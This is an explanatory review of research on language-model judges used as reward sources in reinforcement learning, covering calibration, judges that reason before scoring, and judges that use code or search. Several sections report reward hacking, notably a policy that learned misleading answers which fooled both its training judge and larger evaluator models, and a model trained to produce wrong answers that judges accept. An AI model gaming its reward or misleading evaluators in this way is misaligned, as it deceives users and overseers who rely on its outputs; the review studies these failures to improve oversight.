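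The calibrated judge's run showed no sign of reward hacking, as the average score stayed below the true accuracy throughout. The policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but this is weak evidence of padding to please the judge, because training on the answer key lengthened them almost as much, to 1,049. However, the run lasted only 100 steps, and mathematics answers leave less room for persuasion than essays do. Agnihotri and Kapoor were also testing their own company's judge, though the model is public, so others can repeat the experiment.

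### Hard problems and other subjects

A separate run of 50 steps used the 1,758 problems that the starting model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge was overconfident on these hard problems, giving a mean score of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. The policy trained on the judge's scores reached 74.1% on MATH500, and a policy trained on the answer key for the same problems reached 75.3%. This difference could also be noise ($p = 0.17$).

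Agnihotri and Kapoor blame overconfidence. They report that correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the 1 and 0 an answer key would give. But this run used the reward that adds credit for steps before the first error, which is designed to raise the reward for wrong answers. On a related set of failed attempts, the average fraction of steps before the first error was 0.51. At that fraction, wrong answers that the judge gave a probability of about 0.21 of being correct would receive a reward of 0.41. So roughly half of the reward for wrong answers was probably deliberate partial credit, and recalibrating the judge would remove only some of the rest.

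The partial credit seems to reflect real errors. The researchers took 800 failed answers and had the starting policy finish each one again, first from just before the step the judge had flagged and then from just after it. Including the flagged step cut the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a random step made no real difference. The policy trained with this credit added to the answer key scored highest on hard problems, with 75.7% on MATH500, but its lead over the answer key alone was well within the noise.

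The researchers also checked whether a correction fitted on mathematics works for other subjects. They applied it to 1,024 answers in each of five areas. The table shows ECE before and after the correction.

| Subject | Share correct | Calibrated judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (used for the fit) | 36% | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 48% | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
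| IFEval (following instructions) | 50% | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39% | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 60% | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The correction improved the calibrated judge in every subject but made the softmax judge worse everywhere except mathematics. For the calibrated judge, the fit mostly lowered the scores ($a = 1.04$), while for the softmax judge it also pulled them closer together ($a = 0.72$). A developer can't assume that a correction will carry over, even between two judges built on the same model. With new labels for 100 programs, the calibrated judge's error on programming fell to 0.090.

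### How to isolate calibration

A clean experiment would use one judge and change only the sizes of its scores. One policy would train on the calibrated scores. Others would train on rescaled scores that keep the same order, and therefore the same AUROC, for instance with the log-odds doubled to make the judge overconfident or halved to make it underconfident. The learning rate would need tuning for each policy, or the experiment would mostly measure the effect of update size.

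The experiment would also need a version that is miscalibrated differently for each subject, such as underconfident on science and overconfident on code. The order within each group would stay the same, but scores would no longer be comparable between prompts. If calibration matters for the reasons that Agnihotri and Kapoor give, this version should do worst, and it should do worse without dividing by the standard deviation than with it. A version that uses only ranks, as in Choi and colleagues' method, would show whether the sizes of the calibrated scores add anything beyond their order. The problems would have to span several subjects and levels of difficulty, with answer keys for the final test.

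*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to isolating the effect of calibration, using a judge for agents that operate a computer. A small regression model combines the judge's seven ratings of an attempt into one reward. On one set of tasks, the researchers used a different fit of that regression, and the resulting policy still beat one trained with rule-based checks. But a new fit can change how the attempts rank as well as the sizes of their rewards, so this result doesn't separate out calibration either.

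A clean comparison of the rewards would take many runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 10 runs with each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points at the 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is two points, which is about what Wan, Zhang and colleagues measured for their agents, researchers would need nearly 40. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest three runs with each reward, which would be enough to detect a large effect, but probably not one the size of the lead they found.

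## Letting the judge reason before it scores

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge reads a solution and outputs a probability without writing any text. A reasoning judge first writes an analysis, in which it might check each step of a derivation or compare two answers point by point, and then gives a score or picks the better answer. It predicts its verdict from all the text so far, including its own analysis, so noting an error makes a low score more likely.

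If $z$ is the analysis and $v$ the verdict, the judge's overall probability of a verdict on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(v \mid x, y) = \sum_z P(z \mid x, y)\,P(v \mid x, y, z)$$

A judge could write far too many different analyses to add up, so a training program samples one or a few. With a single sample, the same answer can get a different score on each attempt. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried majority votes over 5 and 16 analyses. Voting made their judges only modestly more accurate, so they sampled one analysis per judgment when they trained policies.

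### Writing a standard first

Some judges write down what a good answer would look like before they evaluate a candidate answer. The judge in *RM-R1* (2025) writes a rubric for a chat prompt or a solution to a mathematics or programming problem, then compares the candidate answers with that rubric or solution.

A judge can catch many more wrong answers if it solves the problem first. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems, until it wrote wrong answers that the judge usually accepted. When prompted to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own final answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%, even though the candidate was still visible.

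A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The 71.9% false positive rate shows that the judge was taking its "recomputed" solution largely from the answer it was supposed to check. But the method needs a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or medical explanations.

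### Training on the verdict

During reinforcement learning, a reasoning judge writes several analyses of the same labeled comparison, and GRPO reinforces the ones that reach the right verdict. If six of eight do, and rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of those six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73.

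A judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time, so this reward also reinforces some bad reasoning. Raychev and colleagues suspect that a judge can learn analyses that work on its training data but stop working once a policy starts writing different answers, though they didn't test this. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) supervises the judge's reasoning sentence by sentence, partly because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its conclusion. It reports that this improved both error detection and the policies trained on the judge's rewards.

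Other developers add more parts to the reward. In *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the judge scores two answers from 1 to 10, and the reward for each analysis is the sum of four parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | +1 if correct, −0.5 for a score outside 1–10, −1 for severe errors |
| Order of the two scores | +2 if right, −1.5 if wrong |
| Distance from the labels | +1 if both scores match, +0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2 |
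| Gap between the scores | +0.2 if the order is right and the gap is at least as wide as in the labels |

If the labels are 8 and 5, a judge that gives 8 and 5 earns a reward of 4.2. Scores of 9 and 4 are as far from the labels as scores of 7 and 6, but they earn 3.8 rather than 3.6. Chen and colleagues intended to favor the wider gap because they wanted decisive verdicts. A developer who wants calibrated scores should leave out the last part of the reward.

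A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 100,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had scored agreed with people 78.3% of the time on a test set with human labels. The same model trained with supervised fine-tuning instead agreed 73.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, 78.7%. When GPT-4 supplied the test labels, the advantage over supervised fine-tuning was smaller, 83.7% to 82.0%. Adding a reward for analyses of more than 120 tokens left agreement with people unchanged and lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 75.1 to 71.3.

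An extra reward can also have no effect. Raychev and colleagues wanted verdicts that didn't depend on the order of the two answers, so they doubled the reward for correct analyses whenever most of the judge's analyses were right in both orders. But within a group, this doubles the reward for either every correct analysis or none, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the doubling. They noticed this afterwards and don't attribute any of the judge's improvement to the bonus.

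Many developers first train the judge to imitate a stronger model's analyses, which is called distillation, and often follow this with reinforcement learning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, had a 32-billion-parameter model check answers against rubrics and kept only the analyses that fitted the known preferences. Training on these raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2%. Raychev and colleagues gained less from distillation. Their 4-billion-parameter judge started at 60.0% accuracy, reached 64.7% by imitating a larger model's analyses, and reached 83.2% with GRPO. The larger model had not been trained on the labels that the judge had to predict, which probably explains why imitating its analyses helped so little.

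### From 2024 to 2026

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) treated scoring answers as next-token prediction. Its judge, GenRM, writes out its reasoning before it scores and uses voting among several chains of reasoning to make the result more consistent, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025).

Several groups developed the idea in 2025. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a single model that writes principles for its scoring and handles several scoring formats. J1 combined GRPO with rewards for verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped. *RM-R1* used distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and its judges beat much larger models, including GPT-4o, by up to 4.9% on average across three benchmarks. *Think-RM* (2025) used the same two stages to train judges to write long analyses. *Libra* (2025) got its labels from problems with known solutions,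 which determine the right verdict on each attempt.

Later studies also found that reasoning helps on fixed test sets. Two models that rated philosophical critiques both made fewer ranking errors when they wrote an analysis first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) finds that reasoning first usually makes judges more accurate on Chinese legal questions, whichever language they reason in.

Yu and colleagues had the policy write the criteria instead of the judge. Their policy writes a rubric, then an answer, and a judge checks the answer against both this rubric and a reference rubric. This policy averaged 57.9 on three tests of following instructions, while one trained on the reference rubrics alone, without writing its own, averaged 54.0. The policy could learn to write criteria that are easy to meet, so the reward also favors rubrics with about ten criteria. When trained against only its own rubrics,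 the policy still averaged 57.2, but its rubrics got worse. A judge that used them on a separate benchmark was right 68.1% of the time, down from 71.7% with rubrics from before reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that earlier papers had shown the benefits of reasoning judges on fixed benchmarks but had not systematically studied what happens when those judges train a policy. During training, a policy keeps changing its answers in whatever direction the judge scores higher, so it can find mistakes in the judge's scoring that a benchmark's fixed answers never tested.

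Researchers from Meta and Yale published the study in March 2026. It follows a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which one strong model replaces human judgment. This "gold-standard" judge was GPT-OSS-120B, set to high reasoning effort. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's analyses as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO. If the gold-standard score was $s$ and the judge's was $\hat{s}$, the reward was

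$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

or −1 for an invalid score. This second stage mainly reduced the share of badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers used the judge's expected score instead of a single digit so that rewards would be finely graded. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

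Most policies trained by a non-reasoning judge eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from that judge. The gold-standard judge's scores fell by the end of training, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. This happened with training judges of every size, though with larger ones the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold-standard score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The Llama policy's score rose because it had learned to write answers that don't do what the user asked but mislead the judge into giving a high score. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected.

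These answers also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which are far more capable models, scored 85.2% and 79.8%. Arena-Hard-V2 also uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs, whereas the training judge scored them one at a time. The two Qwen policies scored lower there, so the exploit doesn't appear in every run.

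### Controls and attempted remedies

The researchers varied the judges to find out why the reasoning judges produced such high gold-standard scores. The next table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The last column describes the gold-standard scores of the policies trained with each judge.

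| Training judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
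| 8B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement on the test set hardly predicts how policies trained with it will turn out. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point, but only the one trained on the gold-standard judge's analyses produced high-scoring policies.

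Judges that wrote longer analyses also produced better policies. The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter gold-standard reasoning, so that their analyses ran to about 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies trained with the 43-token judge hacked the reward more than those trained with the 200-token judge, and neither group matched the policies trained with the 982-token judge on average. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring brought only limited improvement.

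Judges that compare two answers showed the same pattern. The reasoning judge chose correctly in 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning judge in 90.0%, and again only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept a high gold-standard score. That policy had learned to mislead GPT-4.1 too, and on Arena-Hard-V2 it scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3.

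None of the fixes the researchers tried stopped the exploitation. With the non-reasoning judges, they tried KL penalties of four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as the rubrics, but the policies still hacked the reward. The gold-standard judge's prompt already told it to give very low scores to answers crafted to win high ones, because early runs had produced such answers. The researchers rewrote the prompt to target the new pattern of misleading answers and put warnings in the system message, which models are trained to prioritize, but the judge still failed to detect the pattern. They suggest training judges on adversarial answers, updating prompts and rubrics during training, and combining several judges, but they didn't test these ideas.

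### When the gold standard is also fooled

Comparing the two scores was enough to reveal the reward hacking with the non-reasoning judges. But with the reasoning judges, both scores rose together, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the answers. A second model judge can therefore miss reward hacking, even if it is much larger than the first.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that supervising the judge's reasoning process, as distillation does, may be critical. A less favorable explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's analyses may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them gets high scores from both judges. A judge trained only on scores has more weaknesses of its own, and exploiting those won't raise the policy's gold-standard scores. If so, the high gold-standard scores partly measure how closely the training judge resembled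 GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that other models share some of these blind spots, although GPT-4.1 may resemble GPT-OSS-120B because both come from OpenAI. A better training judge could then make matters worse in one respect, because if it catches the tricks that fool only weak judges, training continues until the policy finds one that fools strong judges too.

Zhou's experiment shows how far such errors can spread. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had trained on its own judgments, the share of its wrong answers that other judges accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. Requiring judges from all three families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. These judges assessed each answer without first committing to one of their own.

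A more capable judge still accepts fewer wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on mathematics with judges that answered yes or no without reasoning, and used answer keys to check the results. Late in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 99% of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers, compared with 86% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 47% for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the 7-billion-parameter judge didn't detectably improve the policy's accuracy.

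### A contrary result in creative writing

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported almost the opposite of the March result. Their gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. It gave its verdict without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its verdicts, some with reasoning and some without. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

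The researchers used these judges to train policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold-standard judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. In five of the eight comparisons, the lead was clearly larger than the sampling error in the ratings, though this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

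The most accurate version of a judge wasn't always the best for training. One reasoning judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the stronger policy.

These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge a worse source of reward. The judges that reasoned were trained with GRPO and the others with supervised fine-tuning, so reasoning wasn't the only difference between them. Before any fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter judge trained a policy to a higher peak when the judge reasoned than when it didn't. The researchers also had another model compare the best stories from two of the eight settings. Based on the gold-standard ratings, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges should have won about 69% of comparisons in the first setting and 82% in the second, but they won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. In the first setting,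 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In the March study, the gold-standard judge reasoned, and the judges that imitated its reasoning trained the policies it rated highest. The judges that did best in the October study didn't reason, and neither did its gold-standard judge. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that part of these judges' advantage came from preferences they shared with the gold standard. The October reasoning judges had no gold-standard analyses to imitate, so they most resemble the March judges trained only with GRPO, whose policies also did poorly.

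Neither study used human ratings or an answer key to measure how much the policies had really improved. A more independent test would keep the policy, prompts and training method fixed, change only the judge, and use evaluators unrelated to any of the judges. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models with the help of human critiques, compares reward models this way over 100 steps of GRPO. But the exploit in the March study took hold only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a test this short could miss a similar one.

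## Letting the judge check an answer with code and search

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a judge a Python interpreter. They explain why with the example of a user who asks for a 350-word poem. A judge without tools reports that the poem has 392 words, 42 too many, but a short program counts 321, which is 29 too few. Longer reasoning may not fix such an error, because a language model processes text as tokens, which don't line up with words, and would have to keep a running total over hundreds of them.

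In another example from Xu and colleagues, the user asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Without tools, Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in one letter and 20 in the other, concluded that the second had more, and preferred it. Their trained judge instead wrote a program, which counted 58 and 60 Os and found that the second letter was not all in capitals, so the judge picked the first.

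### What a tool can settle

How much a tool helps depends on the criterion.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Tool | What the judge still has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and format | The poem has 350 words | A few lines of code | Whether the title counts |
| Arithmetic | The payments add up to the loan plus interest | Calculator or code | Which numbers to add |
| Behavior of code | The function sorts any list | Code interpreter | Which inputs to try |
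| Facts on record | The drug was approved in 2019 | Search | Whether the source is reliable and about the same drug |
| Taste | The ending is moving | None | Everything |

A correct counting program proves whether a count is right. Running a submitted program can prove that it fails on some input, but passing a few tests doesn't prove that it always works. Search results are weaker evidence still, because they are text that the judge has to interpret and decide whether to believe.

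A judge that writes code is useful when the checkable requirements differ from prompt to prompt. If every prompt has the same word limit, the developer can write one script in advance and needs no judge. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the hard constraints in an instruction, such as length, format and required keywords, and writes a Python script to check each one. If a script crashes, the model uses the error message to repair it. Each script returns 1 or 0, and the average becomes part of the reward.

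They tested the system on 444 pairs of answers in which one answer met every constraint and the other broke at least one. With GPT-4o mini writing the scripts, the system chose correctly 75.5% of the time. When the same model scored the answers directly, accuracy fell to 60.4%.

### Themis, an early design

Tool-using judges are older than most of the reasoning judges in the previous section. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, described Themis, which is a cross between a judge and a scalar reward model. It scores an answer in five steps:

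1. **Thought.** The model writes down whether it needs a tool, and for what.
2. **Call.** It names the tool and the input, such as a sum for the calculator.
3. **Observation.** A program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model can then return to the first step and make another call.
4. **Rationale.** The model draws the evidence together in writing.
5. **Score.** An output layer like that of a scalar reward model turns everything so far into one number.

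Themis could use seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar and Google search. Li and colleagues trained it on 13,604 examples, each with a question, a good answer and a bad one. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls and rationales for the model to imitate, and many of the bad answers. The training loss combined a Bradley-Terry loss on the scores with a next-token loss on the written steps.

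With all the tools in one model, Themis picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, while a scalar model built on the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna managed 75.6%. The gains varied widely by tool:

| Tool the question calls for | Scalar model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Wikipedia | 92.6% | 93.3% |
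| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |

Weather questions are easy once a tool has returned the weather, so the perfect score mostly shows that Themis learned to call the tool. Google search returns text of mixed relevance, and Themis did worse with it than the scalar model, which had no tools. When the researchers trained both models on the Google examples alone, Themis did better (76.1% to 65.1%), so search can help, but it was the least dependable tool.

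Training on rationales mattered most for questions that needed several tools in sequence. Without it, accuracy on those questions fell from 99.3% to 68.7%, so the model had to learn to interpret the tools' results as well as to call the tools.

### TIR-Judge: reinforcement learning with an interpreter

Themis learned from tool calls that GPT-4 had written. Xu and colleagues' TIR-Judge (the letters stand for "tool-integrated reasoning") learned mainly by trying out its own. At step $k$, the judge $J$ writes some reasoning $z_k$ and a program $c_k$. The interpreter $I$ runs the program and returns its output $o_k$, and all three join the record $s$ of what has happened so far:

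$$(z_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus z_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

Here $x$ contains the prompt and the answers, and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The loop continues until the judge gives a verdict, so the judge can correct a program that crashed or run a second test if the first was inconclusive. After a crash, it receives only the last line of the error message, which saves space.

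The judge trained on about 26,000 preference pairs covering helpfulness, safety, instruction following, programming, mathematics and other reasoning. People had labeled some of the pairs. For others, four open models answered prompts with known solutions or checkable requirements, and a program determined which answers were right. The judge learned to score single answers, compare two, and pick the best of several.

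The reward for each judgment is

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\cdot \mathbb{1}[R_f = 1 \text{ and } R_t = 1]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. $R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict. $R_t$ is 1 if all the judge's code runs without errors and it makes no more than three calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, $R_f$ also requires that the judge use no tools, to discourage calls that can't help.

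A correct verdict therefore earns 1 if the code and format have no errors and 0.1 if either does, while a wrong verdict earns 0. Suppose that in a group of eight judgments, four earn 1, two earn 0.1 and two earn 0. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.476, so the advantages are +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10. In this group, training discourages a correct verdict with a code or format error almost as strongly as a wrong verdict.

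Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the judge. For the distilled version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 10,000 judgments that used code and reached correct verdicts, and the judge learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. The self-trained version, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher model and started with reinforcement learning. The researchers then sampled four judgments per prompt and kept at most one that was correct and free of errors, preferring short judgments with few tool calls. They fine-tuned the original model on these judgments, ran reinforcement learning again, and went through this cycle twice.

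### What the training added

TIR-Judge beat strong reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. The next table shows the share of pairs that versions of Qwen3-8B ordered correctly. Each cell gives the result for comparing the two answers directly, then the result for scoring them separately. PPE Correctness covers knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instructions. IFBench is Peng and colleagues' test of following constraints, and CodeJudgeBench covers programming.

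| Judge | PPE Correctness | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 65.5 / 61.1 | 61.3 / 55.9 | 60.8 / 54.9 |
| Interpreter, no training | 65.7 / 56.7 | 52.5 / 27.1 | 54.9 / 45.9 |
| TIR-Judge, distilled | 73.0 / 71.0 | 74.3 / 68.4 | 70.0 / 61.9 |
| TIR-Judge, self-trained | 75.7 / 70.3 | 68.9 / 66.8 | 69.3 / 60.8 |

Giving the untrained model an interpreter mostly made it worse. It scored 27.1% on IFBench, far below chance, presumably because many pairs tied or got no usable score. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, did better on some tests and worse on others with the tool.

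Part of TIR-Judge's gain must come from training on 26,000 pairs rather than from the interpreter. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained a judge on the same data without code execution. The judge with code execution was more accurate than this one on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly worse on chat and safety. The mix of training tasks also mattered, as judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning did poorly on other tasks.

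On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge did as well as text-only reasoning judges with 32 billion parameters, which scored 75.3 and 75.6. On CodeJudgeBench, where running code should help most, one of the larger judges scored 76.3, well above TIR-Judge. This is probably because a judge has to understand a program to know which inputs might break it.

Running code also doesn't let the judge look up facts. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, the self-trained judge scored higher than Claude Opus 4 in mathematics (84.1 to 74.9) but lower on factual accuracy (64.8 to 82.7).

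TIR-Judge's scores for single answers have no reason to be calibrated. In that format, the reward for a correct verdict is

$$R_c = \mathbb{1}\big[s(x, y_+) > s(x, y_-)\big]$$

where $s$ is the judge's score, $y_+$ the better answer and $y_-$ the worse one. Scores of 9 and 2 earn the same as scores of 6 and 5, and applying any increasing function to all the scores would leave every reward unchanged. The strict inequality discourages ties, which is useful for GRPO, but a score of 9 tells the developer nothing about how likely the answer is to be correct. The developer would have to fit a conversion such as Platt scaling afterwards, or add a Brier penalty during training.

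Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to choose among several answers from other models. It beat a text-only reasoning judge by 3.9 to 6.7 points on competition mathematics and difficult programming tasks. They have not yet trained a policy with it.

### Where tools help a judge that had no training with them

Many developers would rather prompt an existing model to use tools than train a judge. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on pairs of answers. A language model first decides which tools suit the answers. If none seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge. The fact-checking tool splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. The other two tools run code, one for programming and one for mathematics. The model then reads all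 the results and picks an answer.

Code execution helped most on hard programming problems, where judges compared a correct solution from the dataset with a wrong one by GPT-4. Judges without tools chose the correct solution only 26–42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that these judges, most of them GPT-4 models, favored the style of a related model. With code execution, accuracy rose from 38% to 72% for one of the strongest judge prompts and from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Running the programs mostly overcame this bias, which would otherwise have pushed a policy toward wrong answers.

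For long factual answers, the gain from search depended on the judge's prompt. When the prompt only asked GPT-4o to pick the better text, search raised agreement with the correct labels from 63% to 81%. With a longer prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, which has the judge write its own answer first, agreement was 78% without search and 80% with it. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit by rewriting the prompt, without adding search.

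Results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, agreement was only about 56% when the judge used tools, and the ArenaHard prompt without tools did better than every version with them. On another mathematics benchmark, the judge did better with tools. Checking the arithmetic in a solution doesn't help much if the mistake is in how the solution turns the problem into a calculation.

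On simple programming tasks, where ordinary judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered agreement by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues think running code added noise to judgments that had little room to improve.

Search also helped little in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Their fact-checking component finds the claims on which two answers differ, writes queries about them, collects evidence from Google or the model's own memory, and scores both answers. With GPT-4o mini, using Google instead of memory lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%, and the score on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge questions, from 68.2% to 60.7%. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, Google lowered the overall score slightly but raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9% to 55.2%. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results confused the models. Such results can do more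 harm when the model already knows the answer than when it would have guessed.

They also used their system to train policies, with DPO rather than GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own answers, chosen either by a scalar reward model alone or by that reward model combined with the fact and constraint checks. Adding the checks raised the trained model's instruction-following score from 52.7% to 58.2% and its trivia score from 51.6% to 55.3%. It scored 54.8% on trivia before this training, so training with the scalar reward model alone made it less accurate. By default the fact checks rely on memory rather than search, so these gains are evidence for running code and comparing claims, but little evidence for search.

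### Judges trained to search

Training may help a judge search better, as it helped TIR-Judge write better code. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge to search Wikipedia, arXiv and PubMed before choosing between two long answers. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and, only when the verdict is correct, another 0.5 for choosing the appropriate tool.

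Both parts of this reward mattered. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching and guessed. When they rewarded appropriate tool use even if the verdict was wrong, it searched far too much. TIR-Judge learned to write code without a bonus for each call, probably because code that counts words often settles the verdict at once, while a search may return nothing decisive.

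On test pairs like those in its training data, the search judge was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a reasoning judge of the same size trained on the same pairs without search. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of search. For each pair, a language model wrote a question about a document and answered it twice, once with the document in view and once without, so a judge that finds the document can choose the answer that resembles it. On two outside benchmarks, the search judge averaged 78.5%, hardly better than the 78.1% of a text-only reasoning judge, although that judge had trained on about 15 times as many comparisons.

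The same judge then selected training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy, whose average accuracy on three knowledge tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0%. A policy trained with a text-only judge reached 47.1%, and the 0.9-point difference could easily be noise.

A newer approach teaches the judge to search only when it lacks information it needs. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for shopping assistants at Alibaba. The judge often has the product data it needs, but it may lack information on obscure or recently updated products. The researchers separately trained an extension to retrieve this information, using a training objective that depends on whether the available context lacks decisive evidence. The results then feed into the same weighted criteria as before.

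Their main judge is also trained not to invent evidence. During reinforcement learning, a verifier checks the judge's factual claims under each criterion against the product data and conversation. It gives 1 for a supported assessment, 0.5 for a partly supported one and 0 otherwise. A claim that cites nonexistent evidence gets 0, and where the data are structured, a program checks numerical comparisons directly. The judge therefore can't get the full reward by reaching the right verdict for made-up reasons. A similar reward might suit judges that search, since they can misquote their results.

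A judge can check some factual criteria without searching. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter judge to grade whether a search agent's answer is grounded in the sources the agent found, and uses it as a GRPO reward. The judge only has to compare the answer with sources it already has. But a grounded answer can still be wrong if its sources are wrong.

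### Wrong checks, needless calls and bad sources

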